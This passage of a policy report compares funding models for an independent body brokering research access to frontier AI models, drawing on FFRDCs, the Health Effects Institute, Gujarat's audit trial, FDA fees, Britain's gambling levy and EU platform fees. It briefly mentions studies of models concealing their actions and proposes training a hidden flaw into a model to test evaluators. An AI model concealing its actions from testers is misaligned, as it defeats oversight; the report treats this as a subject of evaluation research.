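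The contract allows NIST to spend up to $5 billion over 25 years, but the agency orders the work task by task, so the operator can predict little about next year's income from the contract. In fiscal 2024 the center spent $23.6 million on research and development, about an eighth of the ceiling's yearly average. MITRE (2024) announced that the center's current term runs through 2029.

In December 2025 NIST gave MITRE another $20 million for two AI centers, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The centers are meant to develop AI tools and speed up their adoption, so they aren't brokers. But NIST could probably build a broker from MITRE, which it has worked with for more than a decade, and its own testing center, which already deals with frontier developers.

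MITRE's other customers would be a problem, though. According to Gallo's figures, MITRE's six centers spent about $2.4 billion in fiscal 2024. The center it runs for the Defense Department accounted for about 60% of that, and the one it runs for NIST accounted for 1%. If the Pentagon disliked a study the broker had approved, MITRE's executives would have a strong reason to listen, even though the Pentagon didn't sponsor the broker.

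### A frontier model at Los Alamos

Energy Department laboratories are also FFRDCs, and one of them has hosted a frontier model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there and at two other weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

This is the best evidence that a developer will let an FFRDC hold a copy of its model. With its own copy, a broker would have the same protection as a data archive.

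However, OpenAI supplied the model for government scientists to use in their own work, not for outsiders to examine for faults. OpenAI's willingness to supply it probably also depended on the weapons laboratory's guards, security clearances and restricted networks. These would keep out most academics, so a broker at Los Alamos could store a model safely but be nearly useless to a university team.

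Even Los Alamos has had lapses. Gallo recounts that two of its hard drives went missing in 2000. In 2004 mishandled classified data and a laser accident closed the laboratory for seven months, at a cost of $370 million. These incidents are old, but they show that a secure site still needs somebody to check it.

### How independent the centers are

MITRE (2025) describes FFRDCs as "funded by the government but not controlled by it". The first part is true. The federal government supplied $31.3 billion of the $31.8 billion that the centers spent on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*.

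The second part is doubtful. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) examined the five Defense Department centers that mainly produce studies and advice, three of which RAND runs. Between 2013 and 2017 they began about 600 projects a year for the department, which had requested about 93% of them. A center's sponsor has to approve each project before it goes on contract. Defense officials told the auditors that the sponsor's "degree of control" over a center's business affairs can limit conflicts of interest. This control may limit conflicts involving companies, but it makes the center more dependent on the sponsor.

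The sponsor also judges the results. The offices that order studies rate them in questionnaires, and the sponsor uses the answers in its review before renewal. For its 2015 review of RAND's Air Force center, the Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an official said RAND had collected the examples. A review like this can show that customers are satisfied, but not whether a center left out something its customer would have disliked. Neither GAO nor Gallo measured such omissions.

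Rules for individual staff look better. All five centers had conflict-of-interest policies, and a RAND employee who inherited shares in the middle of a project sold them. An AI broker would also need rules about future jobs, since an engineer who had spent a year working with one developer's models would be valuable to another developer.

Doubts about the centers' objectivity go back decades. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) noted that the Defense Department had issued little specific guidance on protecting that objectivity. An advisory task force had also found "significant distrust" of how the department used and managed its centers.

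A sponsor's control can also grow over time. Three think tanks, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained in 2013 that the Energy Department had hundreds of employees second-guessing its laboratories' managers. But GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) found that the Pentagon office overseeing all the defense centers wasn't guaranteed yearly data on their performance. Evidently, a sponsor can approve every project without anyone above it knowing how well a center works.

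#### Growth and competition

Congress has worried more about the centers' size than about their independence from sponsors. The centers' share of federally funded research and development rose from 5% in 1953 to 17% in 2024, and private firms complain that the centers do work companies could do. Gallo calls the spread of a center's work beyond its original purpose "mission creep". Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from establishing new centers.

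Congress also limits how much staff time the department can buy from its existing centers. In fiscal 2018 the limit was 6,030 staff years, of which up to 1,125 could go to the study centers. Officials told GAO that demand was much higher and that they had to postpone work. A similar limit would be dangerous for a broker, because a hostile Congress could cut the number of researchers the broker served without objecting to any particular study.

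Operators rarely lose the contract to run a center. Battelle, a research nonprofit, has run the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. Under pressure from Congress, the Energy Department now holds more competitions for these contracts, but each takes about 18 months and costs every bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department concluded in 2009 that most new operators had performed no better than the ones they replaced. When it replaced the operator of Los Alamos in 2018 over health and safety problems, the winning group included the University of California, which had been part of the previous management.

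Opening the contract to competition more often probably wouldn't make a broker much better. Long tenure helps a center keep experts, as the regulation intends, but an operator that expects to keep a center for decades also has a lot to lose by offending the agency that renews the agreement.

#### The cuts of 2025

The agreements offered little protection when the Trump administration began cancelling contracts. In April 2025 MITRE announced it would lay off 442 employees in Virginia after losing contracts worth about $28 million. That month it also nearly lost funding for its public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which security teams around the world use. The government extended the contract only hours before it ran out. In October the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's only FFRDC, cut about 550 jobs in what it called a reorganisation.

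Under the regulation, sponsors must keep their support reasonably steady, but only as far as this suits "agency needs". A sponsor can therefore keep its agreement with a center but stop ordering most of the work.

### RAND and its donors

In RAND's case, critics worried about donors as well as the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Earlier that year, RAND had received more than $15 million for research on AI and biological risks from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Critics feared that a donor's priorities had entered government policy through a trusted adviser. RAND replied that officials had sought its expertise and that donors didn't decide its findings.

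The same month, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee questioned NIST's plans to fund outside research on AI safety. RAND was a likely recipient. Its president, Jason Matheny, was also a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. He stepped down as a trustee that December to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

RAND's reply is plausible. Few organisations in 2023 knew much about both AI and national security, and nobody has shown that the money changed a finding. But a broker can't rely on that defence, because developers and rejected applicants would want to know who else was paying the people deciding.

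The FFRDC rules wouldn't fully settle that question, because the ban on competing for federal contracts doesn't cover a parent organisation's other activities. RAND, for example, runs four centers but also does other work, which donors can pay for. In 1996 GAO observed that the Defense Department had not historically exerted strong control over what the parents did through their other divisions. A broker's agreement should therefore bind the parent too, barring it from taking money for any purpose from AI developers or from donors with large stakes in them.

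### Who might sponsor an AI center

No agency has yet set up an FFRDC specifically for AI. Stanford researchers came close to proposing one in 2021, in a plan for a national research cloud that anticipated the National AI Research Resource. They suggested using FFRDCs at first, because they can get government data more easily, and later moving to a partnership of agencies, universities and companies. Their plan covered computing and government data, but not access to companies' models.

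An agency outside the Defense Department could create an AI center without a new law. It would have to give 90 days' public notice, inform the White House science office, and make sure it had enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. It would also have to show that no existing organisation could do the job as well. That might be the hardest requirement to meet, since MITRE, RAND and the Energy Department's laboratories could all claim to be suitable.

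The strongest practical argument for an FFRDC is probably staffing. Contractors employ the staff, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply. A center couldn't match salaries at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could pay more than the civil service and hire faster. It would be expensive compared with other public AI bodies, though. NIST's cybersecurity center, one of the smaller FFRDCs, spends more than twice the $10 million that Congress allowed the American AI testing center.

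The sponsor's control over individual projects would depend largely on which agency it is. The Defense Department approves every project at its centers, but the general regulation requires only that a center's work fit its purpose, mission or special skills. An agreement with a civilian agency could therefore let the center's reviewers decide on individual applications, while the sponsor approves a broad program once a year. The center would still have to disclose its affairs to the sponsor, which could presumably find out who had applied to study what.

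Defense centers have fairly weak ties to university researchers, because they exist to answer their sponsors' questions. But the NSF sponsors five FFRDCs, and AURA, the university consortium that runs the Hubble institute, operates two of them. Outside astronomers compete for time on those two centers' telescopes. A university consortium could similarly run an AI broker for the NSF. The Defense Department's 15 university affiliated research centers have closer ties to universities, but they are a less promising model because their sponsors are military.

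Developers might trust the NSF less than the Energy Department, which has guarded nuclear designs for decades. An NSF center could perhaps rent secure computers from a national laboratory and still choose the researchers itself. The laboratory would check how researchers handled a model, but not decide what they could study.

Foreign researchers would have no say under any of these sponsors. Only a US executive agency can sponsor an FFRDC, so Britain or Canada couldn't share control of one even if it paid part of the cost. A foreign institute might be able to pay for particular studies if the agreement allowed it, but it wouldn't get a vote on the rules. The Canadian on the team studying deception could use the center only as long as its American sponsor was willing to admit her.

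## Industry money passed through a neutral body: the Health Effects Institute and an audit experiment in Gujarat

The companies under study are usually richer than any research agency or donor, so their money would be a useful source of funding if the research could stay honest. The usual approach is to put the money in a central pool, from which a neutral body pays the researchers or auditors. The Health Effects Institute in the United States has used car makers' money this way since 1980 to study air pollution. Economists tested a similar idea in a randomised trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

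### Car makers and their regulator

In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car makers argued about how much harm exhaust fumes did, and neither side trusted studies that the other had paid for. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute in Boston, a nonprofit that would pay outside scientists to study the question, and they split the cost of its core research roughly equally. EPA still sets the pollution limits, so the institute can report that a pollutant is harmful without having to recommend what to do about it.

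The Health Effects Institute's board appoints two committees of outside scientists without consulting sponsors such as Ford. The Research Committee chooses studies by open competition, so sponsors can't pick the scientists they fund. The Review Committee examines the results and, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, has no role in selecting or overseeing the studies. This separation makes sense because people who chose a study and oversaw it for three years will tend to think well of it. The institute publishes every result with the Review Committee's commentary, so sponsors can't suppress unwelcome findings.

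The board isn't completely independent of the institute's funders. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve its members, so neither side can appoint one alone. This favours people whom both sides respect. The first chairman, who served for 21 years, was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired. But the arrangement protects the institute only because car makers and their regulator usually want different things. If a government badly wanted its AI companies to look safe, it and the companies could easily agree on a weak board.

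Within a few years of the institute's founding, Congress asked auditors to examine whether its structure and controls were adequate, whether its research was credible and relevant, and whether it had reduced disputes at a reasonable cost (GAO, *Air Quality Standards*, 1986). The institute's weakest point today seems to be its choice of topics, because sponsors comment on each five-year research plan. A rule requiring it to publish every result does not help with questions left out of the plan.

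Still, the institute has published findings that were probably unwelcome to car makers. A review in 2010 found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse, which is an argument for regulating the companies that helped pay for the review. In 2025 a team led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes, while local measures against congestion had done little.

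### Checking the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known work is a check of two studies by other researchers. In 1993 Harvard scientists published the Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The second study, which used the American Cancer Society's records on several hundred thousand people, also linked fine particles to earlier death. The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997.

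Industry groups and some members of Congress doubted the findings and wanted the raw data. Harvard's scientists refused to release the data because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Both sides had a reasonable case, since the rules would cost industry a great deal and the participants hadn't agreed to let lobbyists read their medical histories.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to let the institute see the data if it kept them confidential. The institute chose a team that had taken no part in the original work, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked the data against the original records and repeated the published calculations, and got nearly the same numbers. It then tried other statistical models and added factors that the original studies had left out. The link between fine particles and death remained, although it was stronger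 among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths. The institute published the results in 2000.

If EPA alone had paid for the check, industry could have dismissed it as the regulator checking its own work. Car makers had paid for part of it, so the result was harder for them to reject. Industry money can therefore make a finding more credible, at least to the industry. The check didn't convince everyone, and in 2013 Republicans on the House science committee subpoenaed EPA for data from the same two studies.

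An AI broker could offer a similar service. A second team could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, under the same confidentiality terms, and report whether they reached the same conclusions as METR. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would have two independent opinions.

### What happened to EPA's half

EPA gave the institute $25 million for 2010–2015 and another $25 million for 2015–2020, or $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2013) and its 2019 edition. The accounts in the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) cover more recent funding.

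| Income, year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for core research on air pollution | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Total, including other income | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

EPA's core grant fell by almost half while industry's contribution hardly changed, so industry's share of the two combined rose from 55% to 70%. The institute gave no reason for the drop in EPA's grant. Timing may partly explain it, since the institute's five-year research plan and the accompanying EPA grant were coming to an end.

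The EPA also paid much more for research on oil and gas, so its total payments rose. But the institute can't use money from an energy contract to study car exhaust. By June 2025 it had only about $2.1 million in unrestricted funds, enough for roughly seven weeks of spending.

EPA's support has become less certain since then. In July 2025 the agency confirmed that it was breaking up its Office of Research and Development, as E&E News reported in *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*. That office was one of the institute's two sponsors within EPA, according to Participedia. In January 2026 Congress gave EPA $8.82 billion for the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), but that total doesn't show whether the institute kept its few million. The institute was still recruiting staff and appointing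 fellows in 2026.

So the balance between the payers can fail even if industry does nothing wrong. If EPA stopped paying, the car makers would fund nearly all of the core research under the same rules, and critics would reasonably call the Health Effects Institute an industry institute. A broker with two kinds of payer should decide in advance what happens when one leaves. For example, it could cap the other's share and use a reserve to cover the gap for a year or two.

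### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Nobody can measure how much the Health Effects Institute's safeguards matter, because there is no comparable institute that let sponsors choose the scientists. The experiment in Gujarat had a proper comparison group. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how the state's audits worked before the experiment changed them.

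Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send in a report. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred an audit firm from examining the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports.

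These rules achieved very little. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them.

### The experiment

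The economists worked with the regulator in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, during 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories, mostly textile plants. They randomly assigned 233 to new rules and let the other 240 hire auditors as before.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't refuse. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, at the same spot and with the same method, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

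Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gas. The re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was obeying the law.

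The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the factories they were assigned than on the ones that hired them, so the improvement can't have come from better auditors joining the scheme. Even the assigned auditors, though, still reported too many readings just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* presents as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The result depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues limited their influence, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings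 were genuine, but the evidence that factories became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest.

The dirtiest factories faced the greatest risk from an honest audit report. The regulator rarely took severe action over small violations, but it threatened closure or ordered the electricity cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest audits probably wouldn't have changed much if the regulator hadn't been willing to take such action.

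#### Parts that came as a package

The trial can't show which of the new rules made auditors honest, because random assignment, fixed pay from the pool and re-checks all began together. There is some separate evidence on the bonus for accuracy, because auditors began reporting noticeably higher pollution just when it started. But every assigned auditor became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparison group for the bonus alone.

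Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. If a pool pays the fee but factories still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements. An auditor who is paid well but never re-checked could keep the money and invent the numbers. This reasoning is persuasive, but it isn't a result of the trial. Anyone who copies only the central pool, the easiest part to copy, can't expect the 80% improvement.

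Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also note that the trial lasted only two years, and warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

#### From the trial to the law

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed fee. The new guidelines also require somebody to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

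India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules in August that also require random assignment and bar auditors who have other contracts with the company they examine. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and does other business with, would fail the requirement on other contracts. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and also let companies commission their own audits. A factory might therefore reward a lenient auditor with extra work, a kind of favour that random assignment should prevent.

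### What the two cases support together

Industry money seems compatible with honest results when the company that pays can't choose, reward or dismiss its examiner, though the evidence from each case is incomplete. The Health Effects Institute has spent industry's money for decades and published findings that hurt industry, but there is no comparison group. The Gujarat experiment had one, but the researchers raised the money in its pool for the study instead of collecting it from the factories. The trial didn't test the system the state adopted afterwards, which does use the factories' money.

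It is still good evidence, because the two cases have different weaknesses. The institute shows that scientists can take industry's money and stay honest. The trial shows that auditors chosen by the companies they audit may lie even when professional rules forbid it. This should worry anyone who relies on conflict-of-interest policies to keep AI evaluators independent. METR and Transluce have much more to lose from a false report than a small audit firm in Surat did, so they are unlikely to invent results. But a developer that chooses its evaluators can still favour the ones who ask easier questions.

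### Why the same rules would be harder to apply to AI

Gujarat's regulator could draw on dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five developers paid equal shares into a pool and one left, the pool would lose a fifth of its money, so each developer could pressure the body that ran it by threatening to leave. The Health Effects Institute has about 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors, and in most cases it could survive if one of them left.

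There are also few qualified evaluators, and they specialise. SecureBio, for example, studies biological risks, so a lottery can't assign it to find out whether a model deceives its testers. If only two organisations could do a particular assessment and one had a conflict of interest, only one candidate would remain and there could be no lottery. Evaluators also need months to learn a developer's systems. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year. A pool could choose an evaluator at random from those with the right skills and appoint it for two or three years, during which the developer couldn't dismiss it.

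Random assignment suits audits better than research. The four researchers who want to study deception already have a question, so it would be silly to assign them a different one by lottery. For research like theirs, a broker should copy the Health Effects Institute and have one committee choose studies and another review the results. The broker could still use a lottery to decide which of its engineers checks a developer's claim that the access the researchers want is impossible.

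The most serious difference is probably that an AI evaluation can't be re-checked cheaply. In Gujarat a second team could go back to the same pipe ten days later and repeat the reading. Suppose the four researchers report that a model concealed its actions in one run out of twelve. A second team would need the same version of the model, the same depth of access and a lot of computing. If it found concealment in one run out of thirty, the first team might have been careless, or the second team might only have worded its prompts differently. A bonus for accuracy would therefore be risky, because it would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever did the checking.

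A broker could sometimes test the evaluators instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A broker could have a hidden flaw trained into a model and give that model to several evaluators. This would show which of them were competent. It would also show whether they were willing to embarrass a developer, but only if they believed the flaw was the developer's own, so the developer would have to help with the deception and not warn them.

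Neither case offers a way to get access to a closed model. Pollution researchers didn't need a company's permission to measure the air over a city, and under the 2025 rules, a government-assigned auditor in India can enter a factory and take samples.

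## Compulsory levies and user fees: drug review, gambling research and EU platform supervision

Developers can't opt out of a tax the way they can leave a voluntary pool. Governments already make several industries pay for the public bodies that check them or study the harm they do. American drug companies pay towards the review of their medicines, British gambling operators pay for research and treatment, and the largest online platforms pay the European Union's costs of supervising them. An AI broker could raise money in any of these ways, though each leaves the payers with a different kind of influence.

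### What drug companies pay

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviews in 1992, when the agency had too few reviewers and companies complained of long waits. In fiscal year 2027 an application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, and one that doesn't costs half as much. A company also pays $416,857 a year for each approved prescription drug, with some exceptions.

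Only the charge for applications is a user fee in the strict sense. A company owes the yearly charge even if it asks the FDA for nothing, so that charge works more like a levy. The yearly charge brings in 80% of the money, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. Relying mostly on it keeps the agency's income fairly steady, because the number of approved drugs changes less from year to year than the number of new applications.

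The FDA sets its fee rates by dividing a revenue total among the payers it expects. For 2027 the total was about $1.5 billion before adjustments, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Fees have covered roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs in recent years. By law, they can't replace the money that Congress appropriates. Congress also keeps some yearly control over the fees, because companies don't owe the annual charge until Congress passes a spending act that lets the FDA collect it.

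Fees can rise sharply and unexpectedly. Factories that make certain over-the-counter drugs paid $19,188 each in 2026 and owe $47,891 in 2027, although the program's base revenue rose by only 11.5%. A large company would hardly notice the increase, but a small one might struggle to pay it.

Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and has done so six times. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how much companies will pay and what service they will get, and sets out the result in a "commitment letter". The FDA meets patient and consumer groups separately. The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA released its proposed letter for the following five years in August 2026 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the new deal as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than the one before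 it, with less hiring.

### Speed, safety and capture

Drug reviews have become much faster since the fees began. The FDA took more than 29 months on average in 1992, while the median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. These figures come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a business lobby's letter in favour of renewing the fees. The letter probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because it compares an average with a median, and a few very slow reviews can raise an average a lot. But GAO, which audits for Congress, also found in 2002 that approval had become much quicker.

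The evidence on safety is less clear. GAO found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, about 3.1% of the new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 and about 3.5% of those approved in the next eight years. That difference is too small to prove anything. The fees also came with review deadlines, and in 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. After the FDA disputed some of their data, they issued corrections but kept their main conclusion. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadlines, but the drugs approved just before them may also have been difficult cases that took longer to decide.

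Critics of the fees argue that an agency that gets most of its money from companies comes to see them as customers. The fee structure partly addresses this concern. A company pays when it applies, so the FDA keeps the money even if it rejects the drug. An approval adds a new source of yearly fees, but because the FDA aims for a set total, this mostly lowers what other companies pay.

Companies have more influence over the five-yearly talks. The proposed letter for 2028–2032 would give applicants two new meetings about problems at their factories and earlier comments on their labels. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomes both and wants the FDA to send fewer rejection letters for drugs that it eventually approves. These changes may well help patients, who gain nothing when a factory fault delays a good drug, but applicants want all of them. Companies seem to have bought faster, more convenient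 reviews, but there is little evidence that they have bought approvals.

Both the industry and the Trump administration influence the talks. FDA officials presented the latest deal as reflecting the administration's priorities, according to RAPS's *Graham*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that one official didn't expect the November elections to affect the renewal of the fees. The new Congress will therefore probably pass something close to the deal.

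An AI broker could charge developers fees, as the FDA charges drug companies, without negotiating the terms with them. If developers bargained with the broker every five years, they might offer more money for a longer period to review drafts or a limit on the number of studies per model. Neither would interfere with any particular study, but together they would make all studies less useful. The legislature should set the broker's goals and funding, and developers should comment on them in public like everyone else.

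### Britain's gambling levy

Gambling operators in Great Britain used to have to contribute to research, education and treatment but could choose how much (Duncalf, *White Paper Series*). Most of the money went to a charity, GambleAware. Some operators gave as little as £1, so the charity couldn't rely on its income, and many researchers were uneasy about taking money that the industry could withdraw. A compulsory levy replaced these payments on 6 April 2025, and GambleAware announced that summer that it would close by the end of March 2026.

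Each operator now pays a percentage of its gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus the winnings they receive. The rate for most online operators is 1.1%, according to the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*. Betting shops and land-based casinos pay 0.5%, and the lowest rate is 0.1%. An online casino that took £500 million in stakes and paid out £400 million would owe £1.1 million.

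The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, the minister for creative industries told Parliament (Murray, 2025). About 83% of it came from online and other remote operators, according to a later written answer, *Gambling* (Murray, 2025).

The government decided to spend half the money on treatment, 30% on prevention and 20% on research. The research share, about £24 million for the first year, goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that also oversees the funder of the UK Data Service. Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy* reports that this money is already backing a new national centre for research on gambling harm. Operators can't choose the researchers or withhold money from a critic. The fixed share also protects research funding from competition with treatment, which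 would usually look more urgent to a minister dividing the money each year.

The regulator, the Gambling Commission, invoices operators each September. It bases the invoices on activity in the previous financial year, according to its *Timing of the statutory levy*. Operators pay because they need a licence, and Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September* reports that those that don't pay can lose it. Britain and the United States don't require a general licence to build or sell a frontier model, so an AI levy there would need some other penalty, such as the interest and fines that tax authorities charge.

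The change of system was hard on some charities that treat gamblers, which complained that they didn't know who would fund them once GambleAware had gone. The levy also has a longer-term flaw. Its income depends on how much people lose, so the research budget would shrink if the research helped people to gamble less. An AI broker funded by a fixed percentage of developers' revenue would have a similar problem, since its budget would fall if a study of deceptive models frightened away customers. It would be better for the law to fix the broker's budget and use revenue only to divide the bill among developers.

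Ministers have also kept control of the levy. They set the rates and direct the Gambling Commission in collecting it. A later government could probably change the research share. The government has promised to publish a report on the spending every year, so Parliament can at least see how the money is used. Murray (2026), in *Gambling*, expected the first report in the summer of 2026.

Operators also used to pay money to good causes when they settled cases with the regulator. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided that these payments would go to the Treasury instead, partly to avoid running a second funding system beside the levy (*Consolidated Fund to receive regulatory settlement money*, Gambling Commission, 2026). An AI levy would face more competition from parallel funding, because Anthropic and OpenAI could keep supporting evaluators of their choice while paying it.

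### The EU's charge on large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines that about a tenth of the EU's population uses every month. The European Commission supervises these services and charges them for the cost. Each year it estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides the total among the services, mainly by their number of users.

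No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income (profit). A group that made €10 billion would owe at most €5 million, however many people used its platforms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) requires the other platforms to cover the shortfall in proportion to their normal charges. A company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta has complained about this because its own bill rises when a rival has huge numbers of users but no profit.

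The platform levy has raised enough money, though not very precisely. The Commission charged about €58 million in 2024 for 2025, Euronews (2025) reported, but it spent only €42.6 million because it hired staff later than planned. It charged €54.8 million in 2025, and every platform paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Platforms get the surplus back through lower bills. The Commission expects supervision to cost €58.5 million in 2027 but plans to charge only €42.9 million, according to its *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026).

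Researchers have benefited little directly from the money so far. The act gives them a right to request some platform data, but the Commission's accounts for 2025 list only about €10,000 for preparing that access, apart from staff time and a share of the IT budget. A levy that funds supervision in general can easily leave research with only what is left over, so a broker would need a reserved share, as gambling research has.

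#### Meta and TikTok in court

Meta and TikTok both challenged their first bills, for 2023. To compare the platforms fairly, the Commission had ignored the companies' own user counts and estimated the numbers with data from two outside firms. It described its method in an annex to each bill.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the supervision fees charged to Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use the same method for every platform. But it held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU rule that national experts see in draft and that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by putting the method in an annex.

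The companies didn't get their money back. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it worried that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to do its job. It therefore kept the bills in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, so that the Commission can write a proper rule. The Commission told Brussels Signal that the ruling required only a formal correction (*Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025).

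The Commission nevertheless appealed in Meta's case on 20 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. By March 2026 eleven cases about the fees were under way, including new ones from Google, Amazon and the German fashion retailer Zalando. The user-counting method was still causing uncertainty in August, when Brandstätter (2026) pointed out in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that it could also decide whether smaller services count as large platforms.

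Still, the Commission has kept its income through three years of litigation, which no voluntary fund could expect to do. It could have avoided much of the trouble by putting the counting method in the original rules. An AI levy would invite similar lawsuits, so its statute should specify how to measure whatever the levy is based on.

In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties apply four months after such a decision, so OpenAI will probably become liable for the fee in December. But OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025, and if that continues the profit-based cap will reduce its fee to zero. Profit is a poor basis for charging AI developers, because some of the most important ones may not make any for years.

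### What an AI levy could be based on

An AI levy could charge each developer according to its revenue, the computing power it uses for training, or the number of its models that the law covers.

| Basis | Predictability | Ways to avoid it | Small developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Good with last year's figures | Book AI income under other products | Small bills, easy to exempt | Small bills if the developer gives the model away |
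| Training compute | Poor, because large runs are irregular | Under-report, or train in ways the law doesn't count | Small bills unless they attempt a large run | Same bills as closed models |
| Number of covered models | Fair | Release several versions as one model | Heavy bills if every model costs the same | Disputes over who pays for modified copies |

Revenue is the easiest levy base to check because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. It is harder to decide which revenue comes from AI. OpenAI mostly sells access to its models, but Google also puts its models into search and office software, and it could attribute most of that income to the older products rather than to AI. The law could set a rough rule for such products, though the companies would certainly argue about it.

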